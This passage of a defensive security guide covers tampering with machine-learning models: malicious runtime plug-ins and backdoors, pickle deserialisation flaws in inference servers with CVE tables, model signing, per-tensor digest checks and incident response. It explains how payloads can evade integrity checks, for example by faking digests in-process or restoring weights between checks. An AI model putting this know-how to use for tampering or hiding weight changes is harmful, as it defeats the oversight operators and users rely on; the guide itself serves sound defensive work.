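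A load-time weight swap happens once, but a malicious plug-in runs at every prediction, so the plug-in can alter some answers and not others. It also stays in the runtime when the victim replaces a suspicious model with a clean copy. During training, it can restore a backdoor after the victim has tried to remove it.

Plug-ins can alter weights too. Rahaman and colleagues' code recorded during training which weights mattered most, then reversed the signs of 25 of them when the model was deployed. The change took about a millisecond and cut one ImageNet model's accuracy from 89.0% to 0.5%. Comparing the weights in memory with the originals would catch this attack, but not the one on TensorRT's class scores.

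### Servers that unpickle messages from a network

An *inference server* loads a model and answers requests from many users. Large models often run across several processes or machines, which exchange requests, tensors and status messages. Several popular servers sent this data as pickles through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python function `recv_pyobj` receives a message and unpickles it immediately.

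Anyone who can send a message to such a server can therefore make it run code, just as a malicious pickle file does when a user loads it. Storing the model in safetensors format doesn't prevent this. PyTorch's restricted loader doesn't either, because the server calls Python's `pickle` module directly. Once the attacker's code is running, it can steal data or change the weights in memory, as Sleepy Pickle does.

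Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces how the mistake spread. The firm found it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied code from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". The firm also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet. That is an upper limit on the number of exposed servers with this flaw, since many programs use ZeroMQ without pickle.

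The table lists the main disclosures from 2025 and 2026. In each, a server, or software that works with one, loads serialised data from outside.

| Software | Where the unsafe data came in | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2025-29783 | Connection to Mooncake, which shares cached data between machines | Before 0.8.0 | 0.8.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-32444 | Connection to Mooncake | 0.6.5 to before 0.8.5 | 0.8.5 |
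| vLLM, CVE-2025-30165 | Messages between machines in the old V0 engine | 0.5.2 to 0.8.5.post1 | None; use the V1 engine |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-62164 | Numerical prompts sent by users | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 |
| TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254 | The part that runs models from Python | Before 0.18.2 | 0.18.2 |
| TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-33255 | Server that coordinates processes | Before 1.2 | 1.2.1, on NVIDIA's advice |
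| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | Image and video generation; a system that splits work between machines | Before 0.5.10 | 0.5.10 |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | Messages between processes | 0.3.9 to before 0.5.6 | 0.5.6 |

The danger of each flaw depends on who can reach the vulnerable code. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* describes the most exposed route, because users can send the data through vLLM's normal interface. The server passed that data to `torch.load` without enough checks, which could corrupt memory, crash the server and possibly let an attacker run code.

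In the Mooncake case, the attacker needed network access to the server. MITRE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) notes that the vulnerable sockets listened on every network interface, which made such access more likely. Averlon's *CVE-2025-29783* describes the earlier, similar flaw that version 0.8.0 fixed. Users who upgraded only to 0.8.0 were still exposed to the later flaw.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* records that vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix the V0 flaw, although Oligo Security lists it as fixed. They had already turned V0 off by default, and the repair would have required large changes. Anyone who turns V0 back on in the versions listed in MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) still has the flaw. The flaw is harder to exploit because the vulnerable machines connect outwards to a primary machine, so an attacker has to control that machine or the network between them.

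According to CERT/CC, attackers can exploit the SGLang flaws only if an optional feature is on and they can reach the right port. CERT/CC also reports a flaw in an SGLang script that replays crash records, which an attacker can exploit by planting a malicious pickle among the records. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) describes a critical flaw in October 2026 that attackers could exploit without logging in. It affected only the multiprocess mode of LMCache, which stores reusable results for vLLM.

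Exploiting most of TensorRT-LLM's flaws requires access to the machine itself. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025) lists local access as a requirement, and Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in TensorRT-LLM* (2026) says that only a privileged local user can exploit the process-coordination flaw. But new flaws keep appearing. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24220* (2026) reported unsafe ZeroMQ messages in the software's visual generation server. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24233* records a flaw in the restricted loader that TensorRT-LLM uses for model weights, so replacing ordinary pickle with a custom restricted version did not end the problem.

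### Listing plug-ins and pinning packages

The user should first list every plug-in the program loads. For ONNX Runtime, this means finding where the application registers libraries. ONNX Runtime's *Using a Plugin Execution Provider Library* notes that the application can choose any registration name, so the list should also record each library's path, version and digest. On Linux, `/proc/<process number>/maps` shows the libraries a running process has loaded. For TensorRT, the list should also cover the compiled models and the start-up code. The user should remove any plug-in that nobody can account for or that the model doesn't need.

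This catches an unexpected library, but not a compromised release of a genuine plug-in, which appears under its usual name. It also misses hooks written in Python, because they don't appear as libraries.

*Pinning* a package means recording its exact version and digest, so the installer refuses anything else. This stops a malicious update from arriving unnoticed, and checking each package's name when pinning it catches imitations of well-known packages. Pinning doesn't help if the recorded version was already malicious, so someone should review the code before approving it and, where possible, build the library from the reviewed code.

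Review has limits because (A)iSpy uses the same multiplications and comparisons as legitimate optimisers. An optimised graph also has no standard copy to compare it with, since the result depends on the runtime's version, its settings and the hardware. ONNX Runtime supplies tests for a plug-in's operators, according to its *Plugin Execution Provider Library Testing Guidance*. These tests can find an operator that calculates wrongly in general, but the malicious `Add` would probably pass because they are unlikely to include the number 14.

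### Comparing answers from two runtimes

A better test of a plug-in's behaviour is to run the same model on a second runtime that shares no plug-ins with the first, preferably on another machine. A team that uses TensorRT could compare it with ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor:

1. Check that both runtimes have the same weights and equivalent graphs.
2. Run both on the same inputs, including many from real use.
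3. Compare the numerical scores, not just the final answers. For a language model, compare the scores for the next token after identical text, because a tiny rounding difference can change one word of a reply and then everything after it.
4. Investigate any input on which the difference is much larger than usual.

Untampered runtimes round numbers differently, so the comparison needs a tolerance. The tolerance should apply to the largest difference on each input, because an average can stay small despite a few large changes. In the TensorRT experiment, the average numerical deviation was only 0.00012.

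If a plug-in alters a share *f* of all inputs, the chance that *n* random test inputs include at least one altered input is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Rahaman and colleagues also sorted each data set into 40 groups of similar images and attacked selected groups. One group is about 2.5% of the images, so 119 random images would have a 95% chance of including one from the target group.

This test fails if only the attacker knows the trigger, because the test inputs won't contain it. Rechecking a random sample of live requests on the second runtime can catch some of these attacks. If the team rechecks 1% of requests, it has a 1% chance of catching a trigger that the attacker uses once, and a 95% chance if the attacker uses it 300 times. Rechecking detects an attack only after the answer has been sent, unless the team holds back answers until both runtimes agree.

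Comparing the two runtimes can't reveal a backdoor planted during training, because both run the same bad weights. People who train models can instead repeat some training steps on an independent system, with the same starting weights and data, and compare the gradients. If a plug-in interferes with 200 batches, as (A)iSpy's settings imply, rechecking 1% of all steps has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. Rahaman and colleagues suggest this check but did not test it. They warn that a tolerance wide enough to allow harmless differences could also hide an attack.

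### Removing pickle from network messages

Upgrading fixes most of the flaws in the table, but the same mistake may exist in a company's own code. Developers should search for `recv_pyobj` and `pickle.loads` wherever a program receives data from another process or machine, and replace pickle with a data-only format. Meta switched to JSON, and Modular switched to msgpack, a compact binary format. The program must still check the data it receives, since the vLLM flaw with numerical prompts involved tensors rather than pickled commands.

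NVIDIA addressed the 2025 flaw differently, by adding to each message an authentication code that the sender computes with a secret key. The server rejects messages from anyone without the key, but it still unpickles the ones it accepts. An attacker who takes over one machine that holds the key can therefore run code on the others.

Until developers have replaced pickle, administrators should keep these ports off the public internet and let only the machines that need them connect. Oligo Security advises against the address `tcp://*`, which opens a socket on every network interface. These restrictions can't stop an attacker who already controls a permitted machine. No measure against pickle protects against a malicious plug-in on the server.

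## Checking that the weights in memory are the released ones

Pinned packages and a second runtime don't show whether the weights are the ones the publisher released. The weights go from the publisher's computer to a hub, then to the user's disk, into memory and into calculations. An attacker can change them at any of these stages, and each check covers only some of the stages.

| Stage | Check | What a successful check proves |
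|---|---|---|
| Training, until the publisher signs the model | None that the user can make alone | Nothing; the user relies on the publisher |
| From signing to the user's disk | Signature on the files | The files are the ones that the signer signed |
| From disk to memory | Digest of each tensor after loading | The loaded numbers match the reference at that moment |
| While the model runs | Repeated digests, or checks in hardware | The numbers match at the time of each check |
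| From weights to answers | Tests of behaviour | The answers to the tested inputs are as expected |

Every later check depends on the first stage. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying it before every use, but notes that this protects users only if nobody has compromised the training systems. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises publishers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication.

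### What digests and signatures prove

A matching digest proves only that two pieces of data are the same. An attacker who can replace a file can usually also replace a digest stored beside it. For example, the `--verify-hash` option for one of the loaders in vLLM, an inference server, compares each tensor with a digest in the same file. This catches accidental damage, but an attacker can change a tensor and write a new digest for it.

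A *digital signature* links a digest to the holder of a private key. The signer keeps this key secret and publishes a matching public key. A program computes the signature from the private key and the digest, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the digest. If someone changes the file, its digest changes and the old signature no longer matches.

The user must still know whose public key to expect. The PoisonGPT researchers uploaded their altered model under the name "EleuterAI" and could have signed it with their own key. The signature would have passed a check against that key but failed against one the user had obtained from the real EleutherAI.

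### Model signing as it stands

A model often consists of many files, so signing each one separately would be awkward. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation that uses one signature for the whole set. The signer lists the files in a *manifest*, with a digest for each, and signs the manifest. The signature is in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.

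To verify the model, a program checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes each file's digest and compares it with the one listed in the manifest. CoSAI notes that a user may check only the files they need, for instance the safetensors version in a repository that also contains pickles. That is safe only if the loader reads none of the unchecked files.

The usual tool is `model-signing`, which can work with ordinary keys and certificates or with Sigstore, a project for signing software. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account and gets a certificate that soon expires, so there is no long-lived key for a thief to steal. The user must supply the identity they expect:

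```
model_signing verify <model folder> \
  --signature <signature file> \
  --identity "<expected signer>" \
  --identity_provider "<service that vouches for the signer>"
```

The tool is fairly new. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package page for the October 2025 release, still classified it as alpha software.

Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and that users can verify the signatures with NVIDIA's public certificate. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so the signature doesn't rule out earlier tampering inside the company. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, reports that Google's Kaggle is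 adopting it.

Hugging Face has an older and weaker feature, signed commits. A *commit* is a recorded change to a repository, and the version-control system Git lets anyone record one under another person's name. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that the site marks a commit "Verified" if its signature matches a public key on the user's account. The badge therefore ties a change to an account, but someone who took over the account could probably add a key and get the same badge.

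These signatures are also difficult to check without relying on the website. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user reports that Git's own check gave a different result from the badge because some public keys were not available to download. Hugging Face replied that it had no date for adding them.

Signing commits is also uncommon, at least in ordinary software. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on 9.65% of 399,520 commits, excluding those by bots and those made through the website, which GitHub signs automatically. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the publisher normally signs.

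### A valid signature on a malicious pickle

A signature covers every byte of a file, including any payload. Suppose that a publisher's computer is infected with Sticky Pickle, and the publisher saves the small model with *a* = 2 and *c* = 1:

1. The infected process writes a pickle file with the genuine weights and a payload.
2. The publisher signs a manifest containing that file's digest.
3. The user downloads the file and verifies the signature. The check succeeds, correctly, because nobody has changed the file since.
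4. The user loads the file without restrictions, and the payload sets *c* to 3 in memory.

A signature on a clean model also doesn't cover any other pickles that the program loads alongside it.

Signatures still help against most of the delivery routes described earlier. If an attacker adds a payload to a signed file on a mirror, in a cache or on a compromised hub, verification fails. CoSAI recommends verifying the signature right after the download and again just before loading, since someone could change the file on disk in between. It also cites a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule an organisation can enforce alongside signatures.

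*BadEngram* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language models that look up stored knowledge in a memory table, tested this kind of check on a full-size model. The verifier accepted the genuine files and, after the attack, flagged exactly the six altered tensors. The attack hadn't changed the table, so a digest of the table alone would have missed it. According to the paper, the verifier can't detect a model that was malicious when signed, or a change made after verification. A signed pickle that swaps weights as it loads is an example of both.

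### Comparing each tensor after loading

To detect a load-time weight swap, the user needs to compare the weights in memory with a reference that the payload could not have changed. The following Python code computes a digest for each tensor. The digest covers the tensor's number type and shape as well as its bytes, because the same bytes can represent different arrays.

```python
import hashlib
import torch
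from safetensors.torch import load_file

def digests(tensors):
    result = {}
    for name, tensor in tensors.items():
        tensor = tensor.detach().cpu().contiguous()
        h = hashlib.sha256(f"{tensor.dtype} {tuple(tensor.shape)}".encode())
        h.update(tensor.flatten().view(torch.uint8).numpy())
        result[name] = h.hexdigest()
    return result

# On a clean machine:
reference = digests(load_file("trusted.safetensors"))

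# In the program that loaded the model:
running = digests(model.state_dict())

# Back on the clean machine:
for name in sorted(reference.keys() | running.keys()):
    if reference.get(name) != running.get(name):
        print("differs:", name)
```

The two digest lists are plain text, so the user can copy them between machines without copying any code. The last loop also reports tensors that appear in only one list.

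In the example model, the payload has changed *c*. The table again uses the sum of the bytes instead of SHA-256 to keep the arithmetic short.

| Tensor | Reference value | Reference digest | Value in memory | Digest in memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2.0 | 64 | 2.0 | 64 | Match |
| *c* | 1.0 | 191 | 3.0 | 128 | Mismatch |

One digest for the whole model would also reveal the change, but separate digests show which tensor to examine.

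The digest must be cryptographic. PyTorch's built-in function *torch.hash_tensor* is unsuitable because it only combines the numbers with XOR, which gives the same result in any order. The tensors (1, 2) and (2, 1) therefore get the same value, although they would make the model behave differently.

For GGUF files, llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash* tool writes a digest for each tensor and later checks the file against that list. The user should choose its SHA-256 option, because the default is a fast hash for catching accidental errors. The tool ignores the metadata, so it would not detect a malicious chat template. It also reads the file on disk, so it can supply reference digests but cannot check a running model.

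Copying a large model out of a graphics card (GPU) to compute digests can be slow. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) computes them on the GPU instead. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel, and then hashes the results in pairs until one digest is left. For GPT-2 XL, the model in the Sleepy Pickle demonstration, hashing on a CPU took up to 26 seconds. The GPU was up to 269 times as fast with one hash function, but at most about 30 times as fast with SHA-256 on the main test card. The fastest version needed 54 MB of extra memory for an 8.6 GB model.

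Four types of NVIDIA GPU gave identical digests, so a publisher and a user don't need the same hardware. However, they have to use the same hashing method, because hashing in blocks gives a different digest from hashing the data in one pass.

### Choosing the reference

The best reference to compare the loaded weights against is a safetensors file that the original publisher made and signed. Another safetensors file in the same repository may have been converted from the pickle file being checked. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) notes that Hugging Face released a tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors automatically. If the pickle file already contained altered weights, the converted copy contains them too, so comparing the loaded weights with that copy will not reveal the change.

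If the publisher released only a pickle file, its raw numbers can serve as the reference, as in the conversion check described earlier.

A user who has a trusted safetensors copy should normally load it instead of the pickle. Comparing the weights in memory with that copy is useful for models already in service, for programs that also load other pickles, and for investigating a suspected attack.

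### When genuine weights fail the comparison

Software often rearranges weights for speed or to save memory, which changes the digests of genuine weights. The usual remedy is to rearrange the reference weights in the same way before computing their digests.

| Harmless cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The loader changed the number format | Convert the reference to the same format before computing its digests |
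| Someone quantised the model | Quantise the trusted copy with the same tool, version and settings |
| Two names share one tensor | Compare both names with the single reference |
| The software split a tensor across GPUs, or merged several tensors | Split or merge the reference in the same way |

The sum of a weight's bytes can change with its number format even when its value stays the same. For example, the bytes of the number 1 add up to 191 in 32-bit format but 60 in the common 16-bit format.

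Quantisation is the hardest of the four. If the user doesn't know how the publisher rounded the weights, they can't make an exact comparison, but they can check that each weight is close to the original. With simple rounding in steps of 0.1, for example, a weight of 1.23 should become 1.2, so 1.5 would be suspicious. However, some methods adjust neighbouring weights to make up for rounding errors, and a tolerance wide enough for them would also let through small edits by an attacker.

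CoSAI therefore asks whoever quantises a model to sign the result as a new model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a stronger method, where trusted hardware does the quantisation and issues evidence linking the result to the original. Without a signature or such evidence, a user who can't repeat the quantisation has no reliable way to check the result against the original.

Many language models use one array both to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens, and a safetensors file may store it under only one of its two names. A payload could put an altered copy under the other name, and a check that covers only the names in the file would miss it. The user should therefore compare the arrays under both names with the stored one.

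### What the comparison can miss

A payload can wait until the check has finished before altering the weights. Repeating the check at unpredictable times can catch this. If the altered weights stay in place, the next check will detect them. If the payload restores the original weights after ten minutes, one check at a random moment each hour has only about a 1 in 6 chance of detecting the change.

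The check covers only the model's listed tensors. It misses any non-persistent buffers, which a PyTorch program recalculates instead of saving, and ordinary settings such as a scaling factor. An attacker could change either without affecting any of the digests. The user can compare these values with those in a clean copy of the model, or avoid the problem by rebuilding the model from its weights and trusted code.

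Digests of the weights can't reveal hooks, but rebuilding the model also removes them. The user saves only the tensors, starts a clean process, creates the model from a trusted library and loads the tensors into it. Hooks on the old model or on the old process's libraries are not carried over.

The most serious weakness is that the code above runs in the same process as the payload. Python lets a program replace almost any function, so a payload could make `state_dict` return the genuine weights or make the digest function return the expected results. Using another library or checking more often doesn't help, because the payload can interfere with those checks too.

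A check from outside the process is much stronger. An administrator can copy a virtual machine's memory from the host and search the copy for the expected tensors, though this takes skill and the copy may not include GPU memory. If the user has to load a pickle, it is more practical to convert it in a sandbox, compare the converted file with the reference on another machine, as described earlier, and then run only that file. The payload can still falsify checks made during the conversion, but the comparison detects any change to the saved weights, which are the ones the user runs.

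### Research on hardware faults

Faulty or attacked hardware can also change weights in memory. *FATCAT* (2026) describes how an electromagnetic pulse during a robot's start-up can make the robot behave dangerously until someone switches it off. The paper proposes periodically recomputing digests of the weights in memory and comparing them with digests in secure storage. Checking every weight before each answer would cause a noticeable delay, so the paper suggests checking only the most safety-critical layers, or running the checks when the model is idle.

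Checks at idle moments also work well against weight swaps. Checking only selected layers is riskier, because an attacker can edit a layer that isn't checked. A bigger difference is that a payload in the same process, unlike a pulse, can rewrite the checking program.

Some checks designed to catch random faults are too weak against an attacker who chooses the new values. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes checking stored intermediate results each time a server reuses them, and argues that a cryptographic hash is unnecessary because a fault changes only a few bits. Adapting this check to protect weights from such an attacker would still require a cryptographic hash.

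*SILK* (2026) describes checks inside the chip, because verifying a model at load time doesn't show that the weights are still intact when the chip reads them. The design embeds a check in the quantised weights and holds back the results until the data has passed. In a test on a small language model, this added 0.41% to the running time, against 1.95% for a more conventional design. It would help against changes to memory after a correct load, but it needs new circuits and can't detect weights that were already wrong when the checks were added.

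### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run software in a *trusted execution environment*, an area of memory that the rest of the computer can't read or change. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware can also produce an *attestation*, a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. Someone elsewhere can check this measurement before trusting the machine. NVIDIA's recent GPUs extend this protection to the weights in GPU memory.

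The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the slowdown is under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost zero for one with 70 billion.

*EnclaveX* (2026) explains that attesting a GPU shows it is a genuine NVIDIA GPU running in its protected mode, with measurements that match the expected ones. This doesn't identify the model, so a separate step must measure the weights. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the protected software computes a digest of the weights once at start-up and includes it in later attestations, so a remote user can compare it with the released model's digest.

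This is strong protection against a dishonest cloud provider, but much weaker against a malicious pickle. If the measured software loads one without restrictions, the payload runs inside the protected area after the hardware has taken its measurement. The payload could change the weights after the start-up digest is computed, and every later attestation would still contain the original digest. The protection would also stop an administrator on the host from copying the memory to investigate.

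Attestation therefore helps if the measured software accepts only file formats that store only data, loads no other untrusted code and computes the digest from the weights after loading. The first two conditions already block Sleepy Pickle, and the hardware then protects the weights from the rest of the computer.

### What behavioural tests add

A behavioural test gives the model inputs and checks its answers. It can find faults that digests miss, such as a hook that adds links to every summary or a plug-in that miscalculates. It also doesn't need access to the weights, so it works on a model that someone else runs.

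Asking the model questions is a poor way to find a narrow edit, though. Suppose an edit changes the answer to 1 in 100,000 of the questions users might ask. A test with 1,000 random questions has about a 1% chance of including one of them, and a 95% chance would take about 300,000 questions. General benchmarks have the same weakness. For example, PoisonGPT's score on toxic language was almost unchanged.

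Comparing numerical scores with those of a trusted copy is far more sensitive to weight edits than comparing final answers. In the small example, changing *c* from 1 to 3 raises the output by 2 for every value of *x*. A ROME edit adds *u*(*v*ᵀ*k*) to the edited module's result for every key *k*, so its effect varies with the key, but *v*ᵀ*k* is rarely exactly zero. Even unrelated prompts should therefore produce slightly different scores, although the final answers are the same. The two copies should run on the same hardware and software with the same settings, because rounding differences could otherwise hide the change.

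This method doesn't detect backdoors that activate only on a trigger. A hook that activates only on a secret word can pass every other input to the original function, so the scores match exactly until someone uses the word. The graph backdoor from Schulz and colleagues is also inactive without its trigger phrase. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that the model generally works, but almost no evidence that it is free of backdoors.

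### What to do after a mismatch

If almost every tensor differs, the likely cause is a changed number format or a different version of the model. A single altered tensor of the right type and shape is much harder to explain innocently. In either case, the user should stop serving answers from the model until they know the reason. If no harmless cause turns up, they should treat the whole machine as compromised:

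1. **Isolate the machine without switching it off.** Disconnect it from the network and from shared storage. Ending the process would erase the altered weights and any hooks.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the machine's memory from outside if possible, and save the tensors from the GPU separately. Keep the original model file, every other pickle the process loaded, the installed packages and the logs. Record a digest of each copy, and don't open the pickles with an ordinary loader.
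3. **Replace credentials from a different computer.** This means every password and access key that the process could read. Changing them on the suspect machine could give the attacker the new ones.
4. **Rebuild on a clean machine.** Reinstall the software from trusted sources and load a verified safetensors copy. Copying the correct weights into the old process would leave the payload running.
5. **Distrust everything the process saved.** Trail of Bits explains that Sticky Pickle hooks Python's function for saving pickles, and that such a payload can also reach other local files, such as training data and configuration files. List every file written since the process loaded the suspect pickle, and repeat any fine-tuning from a clean start.
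6. **Warn the people affected.** This includes anyone who received a model saved by the process, and users who may have acted on its answers.

The list of saved files should include any in safetensors format, since they may contain the altered weights. Any signature made on the machine is now unreliable, and if the signing key was there, the publisher needs a new key. CoSAI describes a more advanced form of signing in which each model's signature refers to the models it came from. An organisation that already uses it can find models derived from the infected file much faster than by searching its storage by hand.
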